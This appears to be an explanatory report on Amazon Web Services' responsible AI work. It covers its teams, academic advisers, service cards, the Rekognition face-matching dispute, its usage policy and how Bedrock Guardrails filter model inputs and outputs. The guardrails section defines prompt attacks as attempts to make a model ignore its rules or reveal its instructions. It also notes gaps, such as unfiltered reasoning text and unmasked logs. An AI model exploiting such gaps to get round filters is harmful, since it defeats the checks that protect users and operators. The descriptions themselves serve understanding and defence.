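# Responsible AI at Amazon Web Services: service cards, Bedrock Guardrails and frontier model safety

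## Who works on responsible AI at AWS, and what do Amazon Scholars contribute?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so that a hospital or a bank can run its systems in Amazon's data centres instead of its own. Amazon launched EC2, its service for renting virtual computers, in 2006. By the time Amazon announced that Peter DeSantis would lead its new AI organisation, its infrastructure covered 38 geographic regions.

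AWS also sells access to AI through Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers send requests to foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and that serve many purposes) without running the models themselves. Amazon develops its own models, under the name Nova, and sells other companies' models beside them. It also supplies safety tools such as Bedrock Guardrails, a configurable filter that, according to AWS's *Responsible AI* page, works with any foundation model, inside or outside Bedrock. Amazon has more control over Nova, because it chooses the training data, than over another developer's model, where it can decide only whether to sell the model and what checks to offer with it.

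### The eight dimensions

"Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for efforts to gain the benefits of AI systems while limiting their harm. AWS divides it into eight "dimensions". The *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), an AWS design guide for customers, gives the example of a property firm that uses a model to write descriptions of condominiums for sale.

| Dimension | What AWS means by it | A question for the property firm |
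|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups | Does the text welcome every group of buyers equally? |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating outputs | Can staff find out why the model called a flat "quiet"? |
| Privacy and security | Obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly | Do a past occupant's private details turn up in the text? |
| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | Do the uploaded photographs contain unsafe content? |
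| Controllability | Being able to monitor and steer the system | Can staff stop the model from offering discounts? |
| Veracity and robustness | Correct output, even from unexpected or hostile input | Does the flat really have the balcony in the description? |
| Governance | Good practice along the whole supply chain | Have the firm and the model's developer settled who tests what? |
| Transparency | Letting people make informed choices about an AI system | Does a watermark mark the generated pictures? |

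AWS itself asks about welcome, accuracy, leaks, unsafe images and watermarks; the other three questions apply its definitions to the same firm.

The list has grown from six headings in 2022, and AWS says it updates the list as the technology changes. On an older version of its web page, AWS defined governance as the processes an organisation uses to enforce responsible practice internally. The current definition also covers the supply chain, "including providers and deployers", which makes customers responsible for part of the work. The *Responsible AI Lens* covers much the same content under ten headings because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness.

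### The teams

Public documents show three groups working on responsible AI. Within AWS, Peter Hallinan leads initiatives in the science and practice of responsible AI with a team of specialists, according to the biography in *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*. In 2025, TEDAI's conference page *Peter Hallinan* listed Hallinan's title as Director Responsible AI, AWS.

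Mike Diamond, the AWS group's principal product lead, explained the group's method at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in 2025. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Diamond used the "three lines of defence", a model from regulated industries in which product teams build the safeguards, specialists advise them, and internal auditors check the result. In his experience, companies often leave responsible AI until the handover to the auditors, when a team with a problem has to redesign its system. The AWS specialists therefore turn laws and policies into practices that product teams follow from the start. A team defines a narrow use, ranks the risks to each group of people it affects, sets numerical criteria for release and builds test data before it designs the system. The *Responsible AI Lens* is a public version of this framework. AWS tells customers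 to treat it as a set of considerations rather than requirements.

Some of AWS's responsible AI work is for customers. Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) profiles Diya Wynn, who at the time led the practice that helps clients build fair systems. Wynn also set up Responsible AI Champions, a programme that trains technologists to advise customers.

A separate group, Amazon Nova Responsible AI, tests Amazon's own models. It signed *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The framework contains Amazon's rules on severe risks. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* identifies Rahul Gupta, a co-author of both evaluations, as responsible AI lead for the Artificial General Intelligence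 (AGI) organisation, which built Nova. Scientists there divide the work by stage of development. One works on the data for early training, and others work on training from human feedback, collecting prompts that make models misbehave, and severe risks such as help with weapons. Claire O'Brien Rajkumar leads a policy and product team that writes the rules the models should follow. For instance, before engineers build an image generator, her team might foresee that it would draw every doctor as a white man, and so require more varied training images.

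The third group covers the whole company. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy with other responsible AI teams across the company. Those teams set requirements for product builders and assess progress against them. NACD's undated biography *Jodi Marlette* describes her as a director of responsible AI at Amazon who leads its AI governance strategy and has advised the board. The biography does not name the central team.

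It is only partly clear how much of this survives in late 2026. The newest dated evidence for the governance team is from October 2025, and for the AWS group from re:Invent that year. The Nova group's survival is the most doubtful. It signed a report in January 2026, but in July Amazon cut staff in the AGI organisation and closed its AGI Lab, according to Li Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported a shift of resources to a single new frontier model. Amazon is still building models, and Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, concluded from its re:Invent announcements in December that it still wants to be more than an infrastructure provider. Presumably a team tests the new model, and it may well be the same people under another name. None of these documents gives headcounts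 or budgets, or shows how the three groups report to one another.

### Kearns and Roth

Amazon Scholars are academics who work part-time for the company while keeping their university posts. The best known in this field are Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), about building social norms such as fairness and privacy into software. Kearns became an Amazon Scholar in June 2020, and his Amazon Science page still lists him as one. When he joined, he hoped to play "both leading and supporting roles" in Amazon's work on fairness and privacy, from product design to talks with regulators. Roth also joined AWS in 2020.

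Their earlier research suited models that make one kind of prediction. In 2023 Kearns, in *Responsible AI in the generative era*, argued that much of it does not carry over to models that write. The contrast starts from a lender's model that predicts whether an applicant will repay. One reasonable definition of fairness compares false-rejection rates, meaning how often the model predicts default for people who would in fact have repaid. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women, and the model rejects 80 of the men and 120 of the women. The rates are 8% and 12%. The lender can retrain the model under the added condition that the two rates differ by no more than one percentage point, usually at some cost in overall accuracy, and an auditor can repeat the count. (Real data are less tidy, since a lender rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have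 repaid.)

Kearns also considers a model that continues stories, using a prompt that begins with a Dr Hanson studying a patient's chart. There is no correct next sentence, so there are no errors to count, and the output changes from one try to the next. A rule that the doctor should turn out to be male or female about equally often would seem to apply to every other occupation too, and it makes no sense if the prompt gives Dr Hanson a beard or concerns a player in the women's basketball league. Tone is harder to check than pronouns, since a model might write about women in a very slightly colder tone, and Kearns knew of no good way to measure that.

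Privacy is also harder to define for generative models. A loan model can leak its training data if it reports 100% confidence about a particular applicant, and developers have techniques to limit how much any one record affects the output. A generative model can reproduce someone's program with the variable names changed, or paint in a living artist's style. Neither copies the training data verbatim, so it is hard to say exactly what the developer should prevent.

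Kearns's solution was to narrow the task, because once the use is specific, one can again say what fair behaviour would be. For example, a company that uses a model as an imaginary focus group may want to remove any trace of abuse but keep the link between gender and taste in products, because it is paying to learn about that link. This seems right, but it helps the customer with a defined product much more than the developer who sells a general-purpose model.

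Kearns and Roth described what they had learned at the company in *Responsible AI in the wild*, a 2023 Amazon Science essay. They had expected to apply their definitions and algorithms, and found that these were one part of a long chain from data to end users.

They learned from speech transcription that testing for fairness depends heavily on the type of data. Research on fairness often assumes a table with columns for age and gender, which a recording doesn't have, and guessing a speaker's race from the voice would be a bad idea in itself. Accents are easier to detect and directly affect performance. AWS therefore collected speech from representative speakers with many accents, avoiding trained actors, and compared the word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, between accents. It also labelled some recordings with the race and gender that speakers reported, so that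 it could check those groups too.

Other problems appear only when customers use the service. In the essay's example, a hospital uses AWS transcription for doctors' notes, and one floor has new scanning equipment that hums at an unusual frequency that no test set included. Errors may rise for everyone, and more for some accents than for others, even though AWS tested its service carefully. Kearns and Roth call this the "last mile", after the stretch of a supply chain that the original supplier does not control. The hospital therefore has to do some of the testing itself.

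Kearns and Roth also came to value AI activism, their term for outsiders testing AI services uninvited and publishing the results, as had happened to AWS. They compare the friction to early relations between software firms and hackers, which improved once firms began paying "bug bounties" for reported flaws, and they favour similar "bias bounties".

### Removing the influence of data

A developer may discover after training that a model has learned from private, copyrighted or toxic material. Deleting the files does not change the model. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), a survey in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compares five methods of "disgorgement", which means reducing or eliminating the effects of such data on the model itself. All four authors had AWS affiliations.

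| Method | What the developer does | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the data | Certain | Very expensive; the new model may behave differently |
| Selective forgetting, or "unlearning" | Estimates how the data shifted the model's parameters and reverses the shift, often adding noise | Statistical | Estimates are hard for large networks; noise costs accuracy |
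| Compartmentalisation | Trains submodels on separate portions ("shards") and drops or retrains the affected ones | Certain | Slower answers, more storage, often lower accuracy |
| Differential privacy | Adds noise throughout training so that no small part of the data matters much | Statistical | Lower quality, above all on rare subjects and small groups |
| Dataset emulation | Trains on synthetic data that keeps the general pattern but stays far from the originals | Certain | Large loss of accuracy so far |

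Some of the trade-offs are large. In image-classification tests that the survey reproduces, compartmentalisation reduced the work of removing data to as little as 0.3% of that needed for full retraining, but increased errors. A flower classifier trained on emulated pictures reached 52% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the real pictures.

Differential privacy has the most exact guarantee. An observer might test whether one example was in the training data, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Two settings, ε and δ, cap the chance that the test detects an example that was there at e^ε × 5% + δ. With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, the cap is about 5.5%, hardly better than guessing. The protection is weaker for groups. For fifty related examples, the standard bound multiplies ε by fifty, which raises the cap above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits detection.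 Achille and colleagues therefore suggest combining differential privacy with shards.

Sharding has its own difficulty, Kearns explained to Penn Engineering after the paper appeared, because a developer that splits a crawl of the whole internet into 100 shards has no idea which of them contain a given picture agency's images. Whatever the method, a model may still produce a sentence resembling the deleted text because the sentence is a likely answer anyway. A copyright owner could therefore see familiar output even when the work's influence has been completely removed from the model.

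### What reached AWS practice

The clearest link between the Scholars' writing and a product is in speech transcription. Kearns and Roth cite the AI Service Card for AWS's transcription service, a public document on its uses and limits, for the checks by race and gender. The advice to narrow the use case is also in Diamond's framework, and Kearns and Hallinan had presented it together at re:Invent in 2023, according to AWS's summary. This is good evidence of shared thinking, but it does not establish who persuaded whom.

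Other ideas resemble AWS's work, but little else connects them. In 2023 Kearns proposed "guardrail models" to filter prompts and outputs, and AWS now sells Bedrock Guardrails, but filtering is a natural idea that other researchers could have reached independently. Kearns also described a text watermark in which a model secretly picks its words from half of the likely candidates. A person writing ten words would match the pattern by chance about once in a thousand times. But the watermarks in Amazon's G7 disclosure cover images, video and speech. In Amazon Science's *3 questions with Michael Kearns* (2021), he cited SageMaker Clarify, an AWS tool for detecting bias, as an example of the field's science in use, but did not claim to have designed it.

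Disgorgement has had the least visible influence at Amazon. Semafor's *‘Disgorgement’: Amazon researchers suggest ways to get rid of bad AI data* described AWS researchers as experimenting with it. The article quoted Stefano Soatto, a co-author of the survey and an AWS vice president, who said the existing remedy was "to throw everything away and learn from scratch". In the G7 disclosure, Amazon does not mention disgorgement in its answer on data quality, which covers curated data, further training and filters, or in its answer on copyright, which offers customers indemnity against claims.

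Nearly all of this testimony comes from Amazon or from the Scholars. AWS credits them with helping to "shape responsible AI workstreams", Amazon Science published both essays, and AWS sponsored TWIML's podcast episode *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns*. The Penn interview comes from Kearns's other employer. In the essays, the two Scholars are candid about what they did not know when they arrived, which makes them more credible. None of these accounts identifies a product that AWS changed or held back because a Scholar objected.

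## What do the AI Service Cards and the Responsible AI Policy tell customers?

AWS publishes two kinds of document to guide customers who use its AI. An AI Service Card covers one service or a small family of models and explains what AWS built it for, how AWS tested it, and how to deploy it well. The cards mostly contain advice. The AWS Responsible AI Policy is a single set of rules for all of AWS's AI services, and it is part of the customer's contract.

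### The first cards

AWS launched its AI Service Cards on 30 November 2022, covering three services at first (AWS, 2022). Rekognition face matching compares faces in images, Textract AnalyzeID extracts text from identity documents, and Transcribe batch turns recorded US English into text. Each card has four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design choices, and deployment advice. AWS also included sample test results, but called them a starting point and encouraged customers to test each service repeatedly on their own data.

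The service cards had precedents. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers, some of them then at Google, introduced "model cards", which document a model's uses, biases and performance, according to *Transparency for AI as a Service*, a news item on the launch. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at the monitoring company Fiddler AI, told VentureBeat that AWS was also building on datasheets, which document data sets in a similar way. In the same article, Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said Amazon had "denied responsible AI" and fallen behind Microsoft and Google, but had a very good history of catching up. She called the cards "very good first steps" and saw them partly as competition with Microsoft. Kearns told Reuters that Amazon decided to issue them after privacy and fairness audits of its software.

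AWS later added cards for other services, such as *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, which checks that a selfie comes from a live person. In December 2024 it announced five more, all for generative or related models: Nova Reel, which makes video; Nova Canvas, which makes images; Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, which share a card; Titan Image Generator; and Titan Text Embeddings. Nova Premier, which Amazon released in April 2025, also has one. That makes at least ten cards. It is unclear whether the later Nova 2 models have cards.

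AWS promises to update the cards as services change. The *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* card still applies to the 7 November 2022 release, while the Rekognition card applies to the 30 October 2024 release. An old date may only mean that the service has not changed.

### The Rekognition card

AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, for example, describes in detail how the software works and what it leaves to the customer. The software finds the face in each image, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector. It then compares the vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. Customers can compare two images, such as a selfie and a passport photo, or search for a face in their own collection. The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether two images show the same person, by setting a threshold for the score, using human judgement, or both.

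The difficulty is that two photographs of one person can look very different. AWS lists seven causes:

- lighting
- the angle of the head
- focus and camera defects
- resolution
- objects or hair covering part of the face
- facial expression
- changes to the skin, such as makeup or sunburn

Ideally the score would depend only on differences between people, not on any of these. AWS admits that no system can do this perfectly, because one that can tell identical twins apart will also be affected by makeup that changes the look of someone's cheekbones. The service does not support cartoons, or images too blurry for a human to recognise the face.

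AWS suggests a threshold of, for example, 95 for identity checks, where an impostor has a reason to cheat, and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos. Suppose two photographs of the same woman, one taken in bad light, score 88, and photographs of two sisters score 84. A threshold of 80 accepts both pairs, including the false match between the sisters, while a threshold of 95 rejects both, including the true match. A threshold of 86 classifies both pairs correctly, but the next pair of sisters may score 90. AWS therefore tells customers to collect pairs of images from their own application, label each pair as a match or not, and try different thresholds until the errors are acceptable.

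For its main test result, AWS cites iBeta, an outside laboratory with accreditation from the US standards institute NIST. iBeta used a threshold of 95 and divided its images into six groups by skin tone and gender. AWS reports the worst result for any group:

| Measure | Lowest result in any group | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 99.97185% | About 28 missed matches in 100,000 pairs showing the same person |
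| True non-match rate | 99.99988% | About 1.2 false matches in a million pairs showing different people |

These are very good results, and they mean that the groups' true match rates differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. But AWS does not give each group's result, so one group could still have 28 missed matches per 100,000 and another almost none. AWS also omits the number of images and the error rates at any other threshold, so a customer cannot tell how many extra false matches a threshold of 80 would bring. iBeta used sharp, well-lit images with nothing covering the face. AWS warns that a doorway camera will probably have different error rates from a phone held at arm's length.

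Small error rates also add up when customers search large collections. If a customer searches a collection of a million faces for someone who is not in it, the rate for the worst-performing group implies an average of 1.2 false matches per search. AWS therefore advises more care with larger collections.

### Outside audits and the halt on police use

Rekognition was already controversial when AWS published the card. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, built a collection of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the US Congress. The search produced 28 incorrect matches among 535 members, or about 5%. Amazon's Matt Wood described the test in a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). But the test involved more than 13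 million comparisons, so if each misidentified member had one false match, only about two comparisons in a million were wrong.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that AWS guided police to use at least 95%. On the same day, Wood recommended at least 99% for police work, with human review. *About Face*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, includes both figures in a timeline. Amazon also reran the test on a larger data set and reported no misidentifications.

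Amazon was right that 80 is a poor setting for police, but it was Amazon's own default, and a police force that didn't change it could have had the same problem. The result of Amazon's rerun also means little without the number of true matches the system missed, because a high enough threshold will remove nearly all false matches. Two years after the ACLU test, a similar test by Comparitech found that Rekognition wrongly matched an average of 32 members of Congress at the default setting. That test could not measure missed matches either.

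Researchers at the MIT Media Lab examined a different function, which guesses traits such as gender from a face, and found significantly higher error rates for women and for people with darker skin. Amazon contested the study. The later iBeta test does not settle the dispute, because it measured only whether Rekognition can match two faces.

In June 2020, after police killed George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition. It extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. The moratorium is narrower than the announcement suggested, as it applies only to "criminal investigations", and police may still use face matching to look for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms and found that this limit first appeared on 26 June 2020, about two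 weeks after the announcement.

Two later disputes concerned whether Amazon was keeping to the moratorium. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that the FBI had listed Rekognition for a project to find nudity, weapons and "other identifying information" in images. Amazon replied that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces and that it had not relaxed the moratorium. Amazon's published reply did not answer Computer Weekly's question about whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Later, documents from a lawsuit alleged that British police were using Rekognition on millions of mugshots. Biometric Update, which had not verified the documents, reported in *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* that AWS denied any breach. AWS still lists the moratorium in the Rekognition card.

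### What a generative card reports

AWS can count Rekognition's errors, but generated text is harder to score, for the reasons Kearns gave, and the card for Nova Premier contains far fewer measurements.

Amazon described that card in its answers to a Stanford questionnaire, published as Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. The card covers severe risks such as help with weapons, harmful content including child sexual abuse material, fairness, robustness and privacy. Its main safety figure is that Nova models, on average, respond safely to over 90% of the roughly 2,400 harmful prompts in Amazon's private data set. At 90%, about 240 prompts would produce unsafe responses. The figure is an average for the Nova family, so it does not give the rate for Premier alone. Amazon also acknowledged that it reports no quantitative benchmarks for fairness, robustness or privacy.

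Rekognition customers therefore get an outside laboratory's result for the worst-served group, while Nova Premier customers get an average from Amazon's own test and no figures for different groups. The difficulty of testing explains only part of this difference, because Amazon could, for example, narrow the task, as Kearns advises, and compare Nova Premier's accuracy for users who write in different dialects.

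### The Responsible AI Policy

The current policy dates from 13 January 2025. It binds anyone who uses AWS's AI services, including other companies' models that AWS supplies. Customers must not "facilitate or allow others" to break it either, so a business has to consider what its own users do. AWS forbids seven kinds of use:

- intentional disinformation or deception
- violating people's privacy rights, including by unlawful tracking
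- depicting someone's voice or likeness without consent or other rights
- harming or abusing minors
- harassing or harming people, or encouraging others to do so
- deliberately getting around safety filters
- performing a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control

The wording of the last rule matters. AWS does not prohibit AI in weapons altogether, only lethal functions that no human authorises or controls.

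The policy has extra requirements for "consequential decisions", which affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety. Examples include medical diagnosis, court proceedings, hiring, lending and access to housing. A customer who uses AI for such decisions must evaluate the risks and put in place "appropriate human oversight, testing, and other use case-specific safeguards". AWS does not specify what is "appropriate", for instance by setting a maximum error rate or requiring a right of appeal, so the customer has to judge what is enough.

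AWS can ask customers what they are using its AI for and whether they comply with the policy. Under its Service Terms of May 2026, customers are responsible for that compliance. If their content breaks the law or a material term of the agreement, AWS notifies them, and they have two business days to remove the content or disable access to it. After that, AWS may remove it or, if it cannot, suspend the service. AWS can act without warning against illegal content or a threat to its services, and it closes repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". Amazon also told shareholders in 2022 that AWS would suspend or end access to Rekognition for customers who break its rules.

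Outsiders cannot tell how often AWS uses these substantial powers, because Amazon publishes no enforcement statistics for Bedrock. Detection on Bedrock is fully automated, and no human reviews prompts or answers. Automated checks may well catch a request for malware, but they are much less likely to reveal that an employer lets a model reject job applicants without human review.

### Where the customer's duties begin

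Take an imaginary online lender that uses Rekognition to confirm who its applicants are. Each applicant uploads a driving licence and takes a selfie.

| Stage | What AWS does | What the lender must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Builds and tests the service, and publishes the card | Test it on photographs like those its applicants send |
| Taking pictures | Advises on lighting, pose and image quality | Set rules for acceptable photographs and apply them equally |
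| Deciding | Returns a similarity score | Choose the threshold and decide whom to accept |
| Personal data | Keeps each customer's images separate | Give privacy notices and obtain any necessary consent |
| After launch | May change the service | Retest, because scores may change |

Staff can easily overlook equal treatment at the second stage. If they brighten some applicants' photographs but not others', they can create a bias that AWS's tests would not detect. AWS gives similar advice about editing audio for Transcribe, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI service cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*.

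To make the decision safer, AWS suggests combining the score with another identifier. The lender might accept an applicant only if the score reaches 95 and the licence number matches its records. Even so, at iBeta's worst-group rate, the system would fail to match about 56 of 200,000 honest applicants, and probably more if some took their selfies in dark rooms. Because lending is a consequential decision, the lender needs some human oversight, such as a staff member who can compare the two photographs.

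If the lender still turns away an honest applicant, the policy makes the lender responsible for that decision, even when a poor similarity score led to it. This is reasonable because only the lender knows its applicants, cameras and threshold. But the lender also relies on a service whose training data it cannot inspect, so its best protection is to run its own test. AWS permits customers to publish such tests if they include everything needed to repeat them and agree that AWS may test their products and publish the results.

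### How Amazon's disclosure compares

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, with one point for each adequate answer. The scores are based on each company's flagship model, which for Amazon was Nova Premier, so they do not assess the Rekognition card. Amazon scored 39, just below the average of 41, and came sixth. IBM came first with 95.

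| Area | Amazon's points | Example of a point won | Example of a point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 6 of 34 | The stages of training | The amount of training data |
| The model and its release | 15 of 30 | Thresholds for severe risks | The model's size and architecture |
| Use after release | 18 of 36 | Permitted and prohibited uses | How often Amazon enforces its rules |

The cards and the policy earned Amazon some of its points. The scorers considered the policy sufficient by itself as documentation on responsible use. They also gave Amazon a point for listing the risks it considered, but not for its test results, because it had published figures for only two of the five risk categories.

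A company earns points for being open about its practices, whether or not those practices are good. Amazon earned one point for stating that it did not coordinate evaluations with any government body or AI safety institute. It earned another for explaining how outsiders can report flaws, although participants in its reward programme must agree not to share their findings with anyone else.

Amazon scored 12 in 2023 and 41 in 2024, then lost only two points in 2025, when the average fell by 17. Comparisons between years are rough because 55 of the 100 questions in 2025 were completely new. Wan and colleagues class Amazon and three other developers as focused on business customers, and those other three took the top three places. IBM even disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build. A company can therefore sell mainly to businesses and still be much more open than Amazon.

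Amazon cooperated with the scoring by writing its own report and revising several answers. For example, it at first disclosed nothing about the stages of Nova Premier's release, but received the point after explaining that selected customers had tested the model privately for four to five weeks. It said it does not disclose computing power, energy use or cost. In July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

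## How do Bedrock Guardrails work, and how well?

AWS leaves much of the work of making an application safe to its customers, and Bedrock Guardrails is the main tool it sells them for this. A guardrail is a set of filters that a customer chooses and configures to check a model's inputs and outputs. AWS previewed the service in November 2023 and made it generally available in April 2024. It has since added checks on facts and logic, controls that cover a whole organisation, and tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

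### One request, step by step

Imagine a shop whose chatbot answers questions about returns. A customer writes: "I bought a kettle ten days ago. Can I have my money back?" According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock then does the following:

1. It checks the message against every filter that the shop has set for inputs, running the filters in parallel to save time.
2. If a filter blocks the message, Bedrock returns a reply that the shop chose in advance and discards any output from the model.
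3. If the message passes, Bedrock checks the model's answer against the filters for outputs.
4. It then passes the answer on unchanged, masks personal details in it, or replaces it with the shop's prepared reply.

The shop pays for the model's answer even if Bedrock blocks it at the last step. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filters skip "reasoning content", the working that some models write out before they answer. If a shop displays this working to customers, they see unfiltered text.

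If the chatbot runs on a model outside Bedrock, the shop can use ApplyGuardrail, an interface that checks text without calling a model. The shop's software sends the customer's message to ApplyGuardrail, forwards it to the outside model if it passes, and then sends the model's answer to ApplyGuardrail for a second check. The shop's programmers have to build in both checks themselves.

### The basic filters

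AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes four filters that look for unwanted content:

| Filter | What it looks for | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Block abuse in either direction |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the customer describes in a sentence or two | Keep a bank's chatbot away from illegal investment advice |
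| Word filters | Exact words or phrases | Block swearing or competitors' names |
| Sensitive information filters | Personal details, or patterns that the customer defines | Mask names in summaries of phone calls |

Misconduct includes criminal activity. A prompt attack is an attempt to make a model ignore its rules or reveal its instructions.

Customers set the filter strength for each content category to none, low, medium or high. At low strength, the filter blocks only text that it classifies as harmful with high confidence. At high strength, it also blocks text that it classifies as harmful with much lower confidence, so it blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. Word filters don't assess whether text is harmful, so if the shop bans a competitor's name, the filter will also block a customer's question about whether the shop matches that competitor's prices.

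The personal information filter estimates from context whether a string of digits is, say, a social security number, so it can be wrong. If the customer has turned on logging, blocked text appears unmasked in Bedrock's logs, so a shop that blocks messages containing card numbers may still be storing those numbers.

AWS updates the models behind the filters automatically, so customers need to keep testing their guardrails, as they do with Rekognition.

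### Contextual grounding checks

Contextual grounding checks look for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. They suit applications that retrieve a document and have the model answer from it. The check scores each answer on grounding, which is whether the source supports it, and relevance, which is whether it addresses the question. The customer sets a minimum score for each, and the guardrail can block an answer that falls below either one.

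Suppose the shop's delivery page reads "Delivery costs £5 and takes three days", a customer asks what delivery costs, and the shop has set both minimums at 0.7. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Grounding | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery costs £5." | 0.98 | 0.97 | Passes |
| "Delivery costs £5, or nothing for orders over £50." | 0.45 | 0.95 | Blocked: the page does not mention free delivery |
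| "Delivery takes three days." | 0.98 | 0.20 | Blocked: true, but not what the customer asked |

The check compares an answer only with the source. If the shop raised its price to £6 and forgot to update the page, the first answer would still pass.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, the most unusual part of Guardrails, use formal logic to test whether an answer follows from a written policy. AWS previewed them on 3 December 2024 and made them generally available on 6 August 2025.

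The work starts before any customer asks a question. A language model reads the policy and translates it into variables and logical rules. Suppose the shop's policy is: "We refund unopened goods within 30 days of purchase. We do not refund opened goods, or any goods after 30 days." The translation needs three variables: *days*, which is a number, and *opened* and *refund*, which are each true or false. It also needs three rules:

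1. If *days* is 30 or less and *opened* is false, then *refund* is true.
2. If *days* is more than 30, then *refund* is false.
3. If *opened* is true, then *refund* is false.

The shop's staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them, and write test questions with the results they expect. AWS has gradually automated this stage, starting with automatic test questions in November 2025. In June 2026 it added a tool that works out what to change so that a policy passes its tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The quality of a repaired policy therefore depends on the tests that the staff wrote.

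When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a claim. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then tests the claim and its negation against the policy's rules and the premises. The claim is valid if the rules and premises rule out its negation, and invalid if they rule out the claim itself. If they rule out neither, AWS calls the result "satisfiable", meaning that the policy and the stated facts leave the claim undetermined.

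| Chatbot's answer | Could *refund* be false? | Could *refund* be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You bought it 10 days ago and have not opened it, so you can have a refund." | No, because of rule 1 | Yes | Valid |
| "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can have a refund." | Yes | No, because of rule 2 | Invalid |
| "You bought it 10 days ago, so you can have a refund." | Yes, if opened | Yes, if unopened | Undetermined |

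For the undetermined answer, the solver supplies an example of each case. The chatbot can use these examples to identify the missing fact, which is whether the customer has opened the box.

The solver first checks whether the premises are compatible with the rules, and returns "impossible" if they are not. This result often exposes a mistake in the rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, AWS's own paper on the system by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of an airline policy. One rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers the airline had refused to board. The language model had failed to make the second rule an exception to the first.

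Logic can also catch errors that language models miss. In another of the paper's examples, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. The reply is wrong because the park sells credits at a discount, and the solver found that a visitor who bought 15 of them could get in for about $35.34. Two Claude models accepted the reply, which would be correct at the ordinary senior price of $35.75 with tax.

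### What the 99% figure measures

The solver's proof covers only the logic. Suppose a customer has opened the kettle's box but never used the kettle, and the language model translates "never used" as *opened* = false. The solver will correctly prove that an unopened kettle qualifies for a refund, and the guardrail will approve a refund that the policy forbids. The same can happen if the model misreads the policy and writes 60 days instead of 30 in rules 1 and 2, because the solver will then prove that an unopened kettle bought 45 days ago qualifies. AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver, but not of the language models that write its input. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, also notes that the reliability of such methods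 depends on the translation.

AWS reduces the risk by having three language models translate each answer separately. The solver compares the translations and, under the default setting, accepts one only if all three agree in meaning. This catches many translation errors, but not those that all three models make.

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", and its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither announcement describes a test. The best published evidence is the paper by An and colleagues, which first appeared three months later and reports a figure above 99% for a different measure, soundness. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly declares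 an answer valid.

Their test used 377 correct and 186 incorrect answers to questions about policy documents. They made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They ran everything three times, for 1,689 decisions, and compared the system with other methods:

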